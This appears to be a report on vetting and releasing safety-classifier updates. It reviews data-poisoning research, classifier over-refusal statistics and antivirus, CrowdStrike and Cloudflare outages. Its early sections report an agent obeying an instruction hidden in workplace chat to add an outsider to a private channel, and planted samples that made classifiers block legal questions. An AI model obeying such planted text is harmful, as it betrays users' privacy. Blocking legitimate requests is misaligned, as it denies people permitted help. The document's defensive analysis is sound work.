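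Two defenses helped. When a model trained to resist prompt injection wrote the variants, false positives on legal questions fell from 98% to 0%. The second defense, a language model that screened the reports first, missed 10.3% of the planted reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine ones. In a batch of 300 reports, 18 of them planted, about two planted reports would get through and the lab would lose about 11 genuine ones. If the attacker used the version that was hardest to detect, about four would get through. Attempts to clean flagged reports often left traces of the attack or deleted the whole text, so a lab should probably discard flagged reports instead.

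The 0% is encouraging, but it comes from one subject and an attack that wasn't adapted to the defense. *Rapid Poison* warns that a more determined attacker could probably get past both defenses. Cruder attacks that weren't designed to hijack the model writing the variants still caused false positive rates of 6% to 9.5% on the targeted requests, and the resistant model might not prevent those.

When a defense writes rules instead of retraining a classifier, a single planted example can corrupt the update. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested a defense that studies each successful attack on an agent and writes a security rule to prevent it. In a simulated workplace chat, they hid an instruction telling the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the defense correctly recognized the attack. But it often wrote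 a rule against adding people in general, when it should have ruled out only requests from untrusted text.

The agent's success rate on legitimate requests to add or invite people then fell from 100% to 36%. It still completed every unrelated task, and the defense still blocked the original attack in all 60 trials. A team that tested only unrelated tasks and the original attack would have approved the update.

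Noor and Jiang then added an automatic check for rules that are too broad. A language model writes eight legitimate requests similar to the attack, and the system narrows any rule that would block them. In a separate set of runs, the check raised success from 52% to 88%, while showing the rule-writing model one legitimate example alongside the attack raised it to 82%. With a different agent, the single example worked better, so neither method is clearly better overall.

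The attack only works on agents that follow the hidden instruction, and three newer models didn't. But the defense also produced bad rules without any attacker. It sometimes misclassified normal behavior, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as an attack and added a rule against it. So checking for broad rules is worthwhile even if a company doubts anyone would poison its data.

*Membrane* (2026) describes a less vulnerable defense, which stores past cases and looks up the relevant ones for each request. When attackers planted cases at a rate of 20%, the attack success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. Planted cases did little because the system rarely retrieved them, and a second check removed over a third of those it did retrieve. However, these averages can hide serious damage to one narrow topic, and an attacker who could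 write directly to the store would do more harm.

### A procedure for vetting the data

The lab should record who supplied each sample, when it arrived, and which rules or training examples came from it. This takes almost no time per update once the software exists. If a classifier suddenly blocks legal questions, staff can look up the samples behind the last update instead of spending six hours working out what happened. The record is less useful when the supplier is anonymous, but staff can still treat anonymous samples with more suspicion.

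At Uber, Pal and colleagues limit how many samples any one source can contribute. In the setup from *Rapid Poison*, a limit of three reports per account would force an attacker to open six accounts to plant 18 reports. Opening six accounts is easy, so a lab should also treat near-identical reports as coming from one source and limit the share of the data that all new accounts together can contribute.

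Computing these limits takes seconds, but they conflict with rapid response. When only one person has reported a new jailbreak, all the data about it comes from that person. Staff can then treat the report as a description of the trick and write their own examples. Ming and colleagues describe a similar process at Sangfor, in which language models work out a new jailbreak technique from collected examples and apply it to already labeled requests from the company's own collection. Outsiders influence the style of the training data but not which requests it contains or how they are labeled. A model still processes the outsiders' text, so it should be one that resists prompt injection.

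**Holding back generated data.** Variants written by a language model should stay out of the training set until someone has checked them. Sangfor's system uses criteria written for the particular threat to check whether every prompt labeled harmful is harmful. This should catch many harmless questions that an attacker has gotten labeled as attacks. But if the check is too strict, it also removes the unusual variants that make proliferation useful.

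People should read some of the variants too. If 1% of a training set is planted and half the set consists of attacks, about 2% of the supposed attacks are planted. Someone who reads 150 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one planted sample. At 20 seconds each, that takes 50 minutes. The reader still has to recognize the planted sample. This is easy if the sample is a question about contract law, but may be hard if the attacker is trying to make the defense miss attacks.

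**Testing narrow topics.** Suppose 0.05% of harmless requests on the hypothetical service with 10 million requests a day are about one small area of law, and a poisoned update blocks 98% of them. The update would wrongly block 4,900 requests a day but raise the overall false positive rate only from 0.1% to about 0.15%. A random test set of 1,000 harmless prompts has a 60% chance of containing no question on that subject.

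A better test has ten harmless prompts for each of 1,000 topics. The weakest of the five single-subject attacks in *Rapid Poison* made the classifier block 47% of harmless questions on the targeted subject. At that rate, the chance of all ten prompts getting through is 0.2%. With an ordinary false positive rate of 0.1%, about ten of the 1,000 topics would have a blocked prompt by chance, few enough for staff to check each one. Uber's classifier typically responds in about 25 milliseconds. At that speed, running all 10,000 prompts one at a time would take well under an hour.

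The list should include subjects, company names and formats such as multiple-choice questions, because *Rapid Poison* found that an attacker could target any of these. To look for missed attacks, staff can add harmless text on each topic to known jailbreaks and check that the classifier still blocks them. Staff are less likely to find this kind of fault, because the attacker can choose a phrase that nobody thought to test.

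Test data also needs protection. If variants of a planted sample end up in both the training set and the test set, the faulty classifier may score better for having learned from them. Uber therefore does not split near-duplicates, or samples from the same attack campaign, between the data used to develop a change and the data used to test it.

**Requiring approval.** At Uber, the program that proposes a change can't approve it or alter the labels used to test it, and a person must approve every new policy before it takes effect. At Sangfor, people decide earlier. The system groups unfamiliar requests and sends a group to staff once it reaches 30 requests. An attacker can easily send 30 similar requests, but that only triggers a review, in which staff decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

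| Step | Rough time per update |
| --- | --- |
| Record the source of each sample | Almost none once automated |
| Limit each source | Seconds, or a few hours if staff must write their own examples |
| Check generated data | About 3 hours by machine at Sangfor, plus an hour of reading |
| Test narrow topics | Under an hour to run, plus about an hour to look at the blocks |
| Approve the change | About 2 hours at Sangfor to confirm the threat and prepare examples, plus a final review |

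Apart from Sangfor's figures, these are estimates. Sangfor's 16-hour update already includes its five hours, so reading a sample and testing narrow topics would add about three hours. In the earlier example, an attack did $500 of harm an hour and a faulty update did $1,000,000 of damage. Three extra hours would allow another $1,500 of harm, so the checks are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of a fault by at least 0.15 percentage points. Nobody knows how often attackers try to poison these updates, but the checks also catch honest mistakes, so in most cases they probably prevent more harm than the delay allows.

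If the lab can't wait even three hours, it can start with a stopgap signature. Staff should still test the signature on ordinary requests before deploying it, because the failure at Microsoft involved signatures.

### Shared rules and popular data

Sharing defenses across agents saves time but also spreads mistakes. All of Uber's agents use a central blocklist of common attacks, so a signature added once takes effect everywhere. This is useful when an attack on one agent would also work on the others. But a rule against asking for "your instructions" may suit a ride-booking assistant and block legitimate questions to an agent that explains how to assemble furniture. A shared rule therefore needs testing on each agent's normal requests and stricter approval than a rule for one agent.

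Community rule sets, to which volunteers or several companies contribute signatures for known jailbreaks, need the same precautions. Each rule should come with the sample that prompted it and its contributor's name, so that users can check the evidence and remove every rule submitted by a contributor who turns out to be malicious. Users should also choose when to adopt a new version, because automatic adoption would let one compromised account change the defenses of every company that uses the rules.

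Sharov advised companies to analyze every file themselves. Some readers of KrebsOnSecurity objected, fairly, that sharing is supposed to divide the work and that no company can analyze everything. A reasonable compromise is to accept narrow rules from trusted contributors after a quick automated test, and to repeat the full analysis only for rules that are broad or affect many users.

Agreement between contributors is good evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose each of three companies wrongly flags one clean prompt in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, all three will flag a given clean prompt one time in a billion. If two of them copy the first, all three will flag it one time in 1,000, and their matching verdicts are no stronger evidence than one. A rule set that counts votes should therefore count only contributors who tested the sample themselves.

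Popularity has the same weakness, because an attacker can download a dataset thousands of times or post the same prompt under many names. Systems such as GuardrailAgent, which collect jailbreaks from the web, are exposed to this if they use the number of downloads or copies to decide what to include.

Widely shared data can also end up in the tests. Two of the crafted files from the attacks on Microsoft appeared in the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, a company that rates antivirus products. Security companies had passed the files to services that distribute samples, and the testers trusted those sources. Other companies could then improve their scores by detecting the files. If a planted prompt gets into a public jailbreak benchmark, labs may similarly train their classifiers to block it and report the result as an improvement. Labs that use such benchmarks should trace each prompt to its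 first known source, count copies once, and have someone read any prompt their classifier labels harmless before training the classifier to block it.

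## Testing against normal use: antivirus updates that attacked healthy machines

An update can do great damage even if nobody has planted anything in its data. Antivirus companies have repeatedly written signatures that matched healthy files and released them because their tests didn't reveal the mistake. Some of these companies later explained what had gone wrong with the tests, so AI labs can learn from their failures.

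### McAfee, April 21, 2010

At 9 a.m. Eastern time on April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released its daily file of signatures to business customers. The file included a new signature for W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows system files and hides in memory. IT World Canada's *The McAfee update mess explained* calls the virus a relatively minor threat.

The signature also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate Windows program that runs many background services, including networking. Malware often poses as one of these services. As BetaNews' *One very false positive* explains, a signature for a fake service will probably have to mention svchost.exe, because that program launches it. The signature must then match the fake service without matching svchost.exe itself. BetaNews suspected that a single wrong character had caused the error. A McAfee engineer later told customers in a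 session that the signature wasn't specific enough, according to 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up*, written by an IT worker who attended.

McAfee's antivirus program, VirusScan, quarantined or deleted svchost.exe. The computer then restarted repeatedly and usually lost its network connection. Some machines also stopped recognizing USB drives, which technicians needed for the repair.

The fault mainly affected computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3 and VirusScan 8.7 with the "Scan Processes on Enable" setting switched on. A McAfee spokesman quoted in *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010) said the setting was off by default. But the British IT firm Centrality found that upgrading McAfee's management software, ePolicy Orchestrator, usually left it on.

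Large organizations used ePolicy Orchestrator to pass new signatures to all their computers, often as soon as the signatures arrived. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) reported the same day that this seemed to have spread the bad file faster. ePolicy Orchestrator couldn't repair the affected computers because they had dropped off the network. By about 11 a.m., nearly a third of the computers in the University of Michigan's health system and medical school had failed, according to *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System* (Reed, 2010). McAfee had removed the file from its servers for business customers by 1:56 p.m., when Krebs on Security (2010) published the company's first statement.

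Technicians had to start each computer in safe mode, copy a correction onto it and restore svchost.exe. One of Bruneau's readers automated part of this with a script that ran at startup, but it worked only on machines that still had svchost.exe. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* cites an estimate of 30 minutes of work per computer.

McAfee said the fault had affected less than half of one percent of its business customers, but never said how many computers that was. Outside guesses went as high as 300,000, which is half of one percent of the 60 million business users McAfee said it protected. Repairing that many machines at 30 minutes each would take 150,000 hours.

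The faulty update seriously disrupted some organizations, even though the percentage affected was low. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reports that 50,000 computers failed at one multinational company, and that a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries. CRN's *McAfee Q1 Profits Decrease On Delayed Deals, Botched Antivirus Update* reports that McAfee expected the mistake to cost it at least one or two cents per share. McAfee offered to reimburse home users for reasonable repair costs, but customers presumably bore most of the cost themselves.

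### How the fault passed McAfee's tests

On the day of the failure, McAfee said the update had passed its quality testing. It then explained that a recent change to the test environment had let the faulty file through. The engineer at the customer session said that a colleague with about 15 years at the company had altered the environment to match the computers of a government defense customer. Nobody had changed it back, so the update passed its tests on the wrong setup.

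Restarting one XP machine with the affected configuration would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, and McAfee had time for that because the virus was a minor threat. More hours of testing without that configuration wouldn't have helped, although the formula for setting deadlines assumes that each hour removes some of the remaining risk.

John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out that VirusScan also should have warned the user before it removed a file as important as svchost.exe.

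McAfee promised several reforms:

- automatic controls on changes to the test environment
- three rounds of tests, in its main lab, a second lab and its own IT department
- a lab that tests updates on copies of customers' standard setups
- a protected list of critical system files
- more audits, including some by outsiders
- easier ways to return to the previous signatures

The controls and the protected list deal most directly with what went wrong. Three rounds of tests are better than one only if the rounds use different setups. IEEE Spectrum's writer thought McAfee had made similar promises after a false positive in 2008.

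### Four more failures

| Update | Cause | Reach | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symantec, May 2007 | A signature for a backdoor program matched two Windows files | Tens of thousands of computers in China | New signatures within hours, but many computers needed manual restoration |
| Sophos, September 2012 | A wrongly coded rule matched programs that install updates, including Sophos's own | No published total; support calls rose to ten times the usual level | A quick fix that some computers couldn't download |
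| Webroot, April 2017 | The company classified a folder that malware often targets as malicious | Hundreds of thousands of computers | Withdrawn after 13 minutes, but business customers waited more than a day for a full repair |
| Microsoft Defender, January 2023 | A rule about Office macros matched shortcuts | Customers who had the rule set to block | Corrected signatures by the next day; recovery scripts revised for over a week |

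Each of these failures would have required a different test to catch it.

Symantec's signature caused trouble only on some Simplified Chinese versions of Windows XP with particular patches, according to Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007). A test on English-language Windows could have passed. Symantec needed a collection of system files from every language edition at every patch level to test against. Neowin's *Norton Antivirus targets Windows files on Chinese computers* reports damage estimates ranging from 7,000 computers to millions. The low figure may come from the 7,000 people who contacted Rising, a Chinese security company, for advice. One Chinese lawyer sued Symantec for about $213 (Virus Bulletin's *Symantec sued for false positive* (2007)).

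Sophos already had a 12-step test that used tens of millions of files. iTnews' *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error* reports the company's explanation that reviewers missed the coding error, someone misread the test results, and the test environments didn't match. Sophos needed its own updater and other common ones on the test machines, and a system that automatically stopped the release when a test failed, however anyone interpreted the result. The company quickly released a fix, but The Register (2012) quotes a customer whose software had quarantined the updater that was supposed to download the fix.

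Webroot needed to test its update on working Windows installations. Even a large archive of clean files might not have revealed the mistake, which concerned a folder, because archived files aren't in the folders where Windows keeps them. The fault was obvious, since the software quarantined even files that Microsoft had signed (The Hacker News, 2017). Bisson notes in *Webroot causes massive headaches after falsely flagging Windows files as malicious* that the update was live for only 13 minutes.

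To test the Defender rule against normal use, Microsoft needed an ordinary office computer with a full start menu and the rule set to block. The rule also had an audit setting, which recorded matches without acting on them. Woodgate (2023) explains in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* that the corrected signatures didn't bring back deleted shortcuts. Microsoft wrote scripts to recreate them and was still revising its instructions on January 23, ten days after the failure.

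### What the test should contain

An antivirus company needs to test updates on a large and varied collection of files known to be good. Sophos found that once the collection is big, variety matters more than size. False positives on obscure files also matter. AV-Comparatives, which tests antivirus products, penalizes products for them because the rule that caused one could later flag an important file (*False Alarm Test September 2017*, 2017).

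The company should also keep a list of files that its product never removes without asking. The product has to recognize these files by digital signature or fingerprint, not by name, because malware can easily use a name like svchost.exe. Such a list could have prevented the worst of the damage at McAfee and Symantec even though the tests failed. It wouldn't have saved the shortcuts, because those differ from one computer to the next.

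Most faults depend on only a few configuration choices, and McAfee's depended on three, so a company can catch most of them without testing every supported configuration. A product that runs on six versions of Windows and has three versions of its own and ten on-off settings has 18,432 possible configurations. Covering every combination of any three choices takes at least 36 machines, and probably not many more if engineers choose the setups well. A company can run that many every day.

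Finally, someone has to check that the tests work. The simplest way is to include a deliberately faulty signature in each round, such as one that matches svchost.exe on Windows XP. If the test doesn't flag it, the company should stop the release and repair the test. This check could have exposed McAfee's altered test environment before the real fault arrived.

### Applying it to safety classifiers

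All four parts carry over to a safety classifier, but the protected list needs the biggest change. An antivirus program can exempt one exact file, but a lab can't exempt every wording of a harmless question, and attackers would add any exempted phrases to their jailbreaks. The lab should instead test each new classifier on a list of requests it must never block, such as a parent asking what to do after a child drinks bleach or a nurse checking the maximum dose of a painkiller, and stop the release if it blocks even one. Given Sophos's experience, a lab that uses its own model to write training data or debug its software should add that work to the list, so that a bad update can't block the work needed to fix it.

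For a classifier, the configurations are the ways a request can arrive: in another language, late in a long conversation, inside a file of code, or on a web page that an agent is reading. Some classifiers also read the model's answer, so the same harmless question may pass with one answer and fail with another. A lab has to test these classifiers with the actual model, and preferably run each question several times.

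It is especially important to check that this test works, because a classifier that blocks none of 30,000 harmless requests may be excellent or may not be connected. Staff can find out which by adding known harmful requests that it should block.

They should also test the software around the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports a bug in that software, found while outside attackers were testing Anthropic's classifiers. One attacker appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the harmful answers. The bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens (roughly a paragraph) after the flag.

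### How many harmless requests are enough

A classifier that blocks no harmless inputs in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how high the rate could be.

Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks a share *p* of harmless requests. The chance that it blocks none of *n* randomly chosen ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about exp(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). So if the test produces no false positives, the lab can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, which is 0.01% for 30,000 requests.

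The last column below applies these limits to the hypothetical service with 10 million requests a day.

| Harmless requests tested, with none blocked | Upper limit on the false positive rate | Wrongful blocks a day at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

If the classifier blocks one harmless request in the test, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so one block in 30,000 requests gives an upper limit of about 0.016%. With three blocks, the 3 becomes about 7.8.

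The rule assumes that the requests are independent. If a language model wrote 30,000 test requests by rewording 300 originals, the test may be little more informative than one with 300 requests, and the limit could be as high as 1%. The rule also stops working if engineers keep adjusting a classifier until it passes the same test. The test requests have then effectively become training data, so the lab needs fresh ones for the final check.

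The test requests must also resemble what people actually ask. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two Anthropic systems set to refuse 0.1% of the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. On Anthropic's own traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Users were refused less often than in the test, but with another collection of conversations they could be refused more often.

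A large test takes little time. At the speed of Uber's classifier, 30,000 requests need less than 13 minutes, though a classifier that also reads answers will take longer. The test also needs little labeling, because staff can run the classifier on unlabeled ordinary traffic and read only what it blocks. If it blocks 0.1% of 30,000 requests, they read 30. Removing any real attacks from those 30 mostly avoids the problem of mislabeled test data that Swanda and colleagues raised. A lab does need permission to use its customers' conversations this way.

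### Anthropic's refusal rates since 2025

Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. They learn mainly from examples that language models write based on a "constitution", a list of rules for what the classifiers should block and allow. Refusal rates have fallen substantially since the first prototype.

| System | Refusals on real traffic |
| --- | --- |
| Prototype, published January 2025 | About 44% |
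| Improved version covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 1.74% |
| Improved version covering only chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Input and output classifiers, as measured in the 2026 paper | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 0.036% |
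| Production version, December 2025 | 0.050% |

The prototype was very hard to jailbreak, but no company could sell a service that refused 44% of requests. Sharma and colleagues reduced the refusal rate partly by adding many more harmless categories to the constitution. They also set explicit limits, such as an increase of no more than 0.5 percentage points in refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations. Within those limits, they chose the settings that caught the most jailbreaks.

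The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase could still be real, although Anthropic said it wasn't statistically significant. If the researchers ran the same conversations with and without the classifiers, the 19 extra refusals are a direct count, and the true rate is probably between about 0.2% and 0.6%. On the hypothetical service, that would be 20,000 to 60,000 extra refusals a day.

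Testers spent over 1,700 hours testing the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. To measure its refusal rate, Cunningham and colleagues ran it in *shadow mode* for a month, recording what it would have blocked on real traffic. The 0.05% refusal rate includes any correct blocks, so false positives were at most that common.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, which is right if the starting point is 0.38%. The 2026 paper gives 0.073% for the previous generation, and from that figure the drop is about 32%. Two of the intermediate versions had lower rates. The production version's clearer advantages are that it costs much less to run and was harder to jailbreak.

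Figures from different kinds of tests aren't comparable. GPT-6 Astra refused 4.7% of the harmless requests in SecureBio's test, nearly 100 times the rate of a system that refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, but most ordinary requests have nothing to do with biology and are easy for a classifier to allow.

### What an average can hide

The false positive rates of Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons classifiers varied widely across different kinds of chemistry. The classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a collection of expert-level questions. They also blocked 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused.

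A chemist could therefore find the system close to unusable for advanced work while the overall share of harmless requests blocked looked fine. If advanced chemistry makes up 0.1% of harmless traffic, blocking 26% of it adds only 0.026 percentage points to that share, and blocking all of it would add 0.1 points. The same arithmetic applies to the poisoned update that blocked questions about one area of law.

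A defense can also block harmless uses of a format. Sharma and colleagues instructed their input classifier to flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. The rule made sense because attackers use codes to hide harmful answers, but it would also block a teacher preparing a lesson on the Caesar cipher or a novelist inventing a language. Few people do either, so the average rate of false alarms would hardly change.

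An update can shift refusals from one group to another without changing the average refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a *probe*, a classifier that reads the main model's internal activity and takes very little compute. They set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifier did. The production version gives the probe slightly more than half the weight when it decides on a suspicious exchange, so it may refuse scientists disproportionately often.

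Sharma and colleagues found that among classifiers equally resistant to jailbreaks, larger ones generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions. In early experiments, they also reduced false positives by finding harmless categories that a classifier blocked too often, adding them to the constitution and retraining. A lab can do this only if it sorts its false positives by subject.

If the limit is 0.1%, a classifier can wrongly block 30 requests in a random test of 30,000 and still pass. If 15 of those requests are about the same small subject, anyone who reads all 30 will notice, but a program that only compares the total with the limit won't detect the pattern. The topic-by-topic test for planted data also catches accidental errors of this kind. With ten questions on advanced chemistry, it would have had about a 95% chance of revealing the 26% false positive rate, and with 30 questions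 it would almost certainly have revealed it.

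## Releasing in stages and rolling back

McAfee's faulty signature passed its tests in 2010, and no test catches every fault. A company therefore also has to limit how many people a faulty update reaches and how long it stays in place. A *staged release* gives the update to a small share of users first and extends it to more users only if nothing goes wrong.

### How a staged release works

Suppose a lab has retrained a classifier to block a jailbreak that asks for burglary instructions as a scene in a novel. The lab first runs the new classifier in shadow mode, recording what it would block while the old one still controls what is blocked. If the record shows that it would have refused 40 crime writers who only wanted help with dialogue, staff can retrain it before any writer notices. The drawback is that the new classifier doesn't stop the jailbreak while it is in shadow mode.

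Next, the new classifier starts blocking requests from a small group, often employees and then perhaps 1% of users. Engineers call this group a *canary*. If all goes well, the lab widens the release in steps, or *rings*, to 10% of users, then half, then everyone.

The lab waits between rings because some faults take time to appear. A program may run out of memory only after several hours, and a classifier that works well in English may fail when people in Japan wake up and start using it.

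The lab should also decide in advance what would stop the release. For example, the software might halt it automatically if the new classifier blocks twice as many requests as the old one or delays answers by more than a fifth of a second. Someone who has worked all night on an urgent fix will be tempted to explain away a bad number, so it helps if the halt doesn't require their approval.

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. It is quick if the old version is still loaded and the update has changed nothing else. But if the lab automatically suspends accounts after ten blocked requests, restoring the old classifier won't reinstate accounts that were suspended because the new one blocked requests by mistake.

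### CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on customers' computers, and the company updates it in two ways. New versions of the program go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files of detection rules, which it calls Rapid Response Content. (This is unrelated to the rapid response that Peng and colleagues proposed for jailbreaks.) CrowdStrike regarded these files as configuration data, not code, and didn't release them in stages.

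CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February 2024, when the company added a new type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The type's definition listed 21 fields a rule could check, but Falcon supplied values for only 20. Any rule that needed the 21st value would make Falcon read past the end of the list of values.

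For five months, no rule needed that value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never had to look the value up. The first rules the company sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they worked.

On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which looked for something specific in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had approved both rules because it was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. Falcon then tried to read a value that didn't exist. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole computer. That part loads early during startup, so restarting often led to another crash.

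The validator relied on the same definition as the rules, so it was not an independent check. Loading the new file on a single test computer would have been a better check.

Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to GeekWire. The effects were disproportionately large because CrowdStrike's customers include airlines and other companies that run critical services. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, not counting Microsoft.

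Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike told customers to start each one in safe mode and delete the file. If each repair took 30 minutes, which was one estimate for McAfee's failure, the total would be more than four million hours. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by July 29, ten days after the crashes, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

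CrowdStrike made or promised a change for each weakness it found:

| Weakness | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing compared the number of fields defined with the number supplied | An automatic check when engineers build the program, in use from July 27 |
| Falcon didn't check the length of the list before reading from it | A check added on July 25, with a fix for customers due by August 9 |
| The tests had a wildcard in the last field | Tests that put a specific value in every field |
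| The validator shared the wrong assumption | New checks in the validator, due by August 19 |
| The company tested the first rule of each type in Falcon, but not every later one | Tests for every new rule |
| Rules went to all customers at once | A canary group, rings and waiting time, and customers can choose when and where to install new rules |

The last change, releasing in stages, matters most because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the fault. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed. That would still have been serious harm, but the crashes would have given the company a clear reason to stop the release.

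Letting customers delay rules has more mixed results. A hospital that waits a day avoids most faulty updates but goes that day without the newest protection. It benefits from waiting only if other customers install the rules first.

### Cloudflare's fast lane

Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Like CrowdStrike, it released its software in stages but exempted changes it thought it might need to make quickly.

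On July 2, 2019, a minor change to the rules of Cloudflare's firewall took down much of the network for 27 minutes, as *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) explains. An engineer had released the change in shadow mode, in which a rule runs but can't block anyone. The rule contained a badly written search pattern that made the software try a huge number of ways to match some texts. A simplified version of the pattern takes 23 steps to match "x=x", and 555 steps if there are 20 x's after the equals sign. Running the rule used up the processors that handled web traffic on Cloudflare's servers worldwide.

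Cloudflare's tests had checked whether the rule matched the right requests, but not how much computing it needed. Other software changes went first to a location that only employees used, then to some non-paying customers, then to three canary locations. Firewall rules skipped these stages and reached every server within seconds because the company wanted to respond quickly to new attacks, although this rule wasn't urgent.

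The planned rollback was too slow because it involved building the whole firewall twice. Cloudflare's staff decided to switch the firewall off instead, but the login system ran on the company's own network and they struggled to log in, so a step that should have taken seconds took five minutes. Afterward, the company promised to release firewall rules in stages, except during active attacks.

That promise covered firewall rules but not every setting that could affect traffic. On November 18, 2025, an automatic update to Cloudflare's bot-detection classifier caused failures for about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare (2025) blamed a bug in the program that generated a data file for the classifier. Of these failures, this one most resembles a faulty safety classifier, because the company constantly updates the bot detector to keep up with people trying to evade it.

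The next outage came less than three weeks later, while Cloudflare was defending customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare had released an emergency rule on December 2, set to block attacks immediately, according to its *WAF Release* (2025). On December 5 it began raising the amount of each request that the firewall could read, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect more customers.

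That increase went out gradually. During the release, staff noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic and nobody needed it at the time, so staff turned it off, using a system that changes every server within seconds.

Staff followed the standard procedure for the off switch, an established emergency tool, but they had never used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. On Cloudflare's older software, the switch correctly skipped the rule, but the program then tried to read the rule's results, which didn't exist. Cloudflare says the bug had gone unnoticed for many years. Websites that carried about 28% of the company's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident within three minutes, so they spent most of the outage finding and reversing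 the change.

The gradual release did reveal a problem with the testing tool before the larger size reached everyone, but the damage came from a side change that nobody considered part of the release. A lab could easily make the same mistake by releasing a new classifier in stages but changing its blocking threshold, or the limit on how much text it reads, for everyone at once.

### What Cloudflare has changed since

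Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare announced that it would treat settings like software. It acknowledged that the ability to change the whole network almost instantly was useful but "rarely necessary". Cloudflare (2026) describes the program, which it completed in April. Most changes to internal settings now spread in stages. Each team has to specify what counts as success, how the change will spread and what happens if it fails. The system can roll the change back automatically.

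Cloudflare also decided what each product should do if an update is unreadable. Where possible, the product keeps using the last version that worked. If there isn't one, the company chooses between letting traffic through unchecked and stopping it. For the bot detector, it lets traffic through, because a few extra bots are better than an outage. An AI lab might make the same choice for a spam classifier but not for one that guards against biological weapons. If that classifier failed, sending requests on the affected subjects to a weaker model would probably be better than letting them through unchecked or stopping them.

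To avoid another lockout, Cloudflare created backup ways into 18 important internal services. More than 200 employees practiced using them on April 7, 2026.

Some of its systems now give updates to free customers first. This makes commercial sense, but a lab that copied it could wrongly conclude that an update works for all its users. Free users of a chatbot may rarely run coding agents, for example, so a classifier could pass the first stage and then block the work of paying programmers. The first group should be small but include every kind of use.

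The reforms themselves caused an outage in February 2026. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff used to remove these by hand on request. Tuber and Trumic's *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (2026) explains that a new program was supposed to automate this more safely. A bug made it request all such addresses instead of only those awaiting removal, and it started deleting them. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes the irony that a system meant to improve reliability contributed to the incident.

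The program worked through the list gradually, so an engineer could stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of addresses. Staff or customers could switch most of the withdrawn blocks back on, but the program had also deleted the settings for about 300, which staff had to restore across the whole network. The outage lasted just over five hours according to the timeline in the company's account, or six hours and seven minutes according to the text. Both figures are far longer than the outage in December, when staff only had to reverse one setting.

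Cloudflare's firewall rules now spend a week in shadow mode before they start blocking, according to Cloudflare's *WAF changelog overview*. Emergency rules can skip that week, but the company doesn't always let them block at once. Its recent choices vary with the risk of false positives:

| Emergency rule | Starting mode |
| --- | --- |
| April 30, 2026: a way to take over cPanel, which manages web servers | Blocking |
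| May 7, 2026: a way around access checks in Next.js, a tool built on React | Off, for customers to turn on if they need it |
| May 15, 2026: a flaw in the web server nginx | Blocking |
| November 18, 2026: suspicious data linked to the Java4Shell flaw | Shadow mode |

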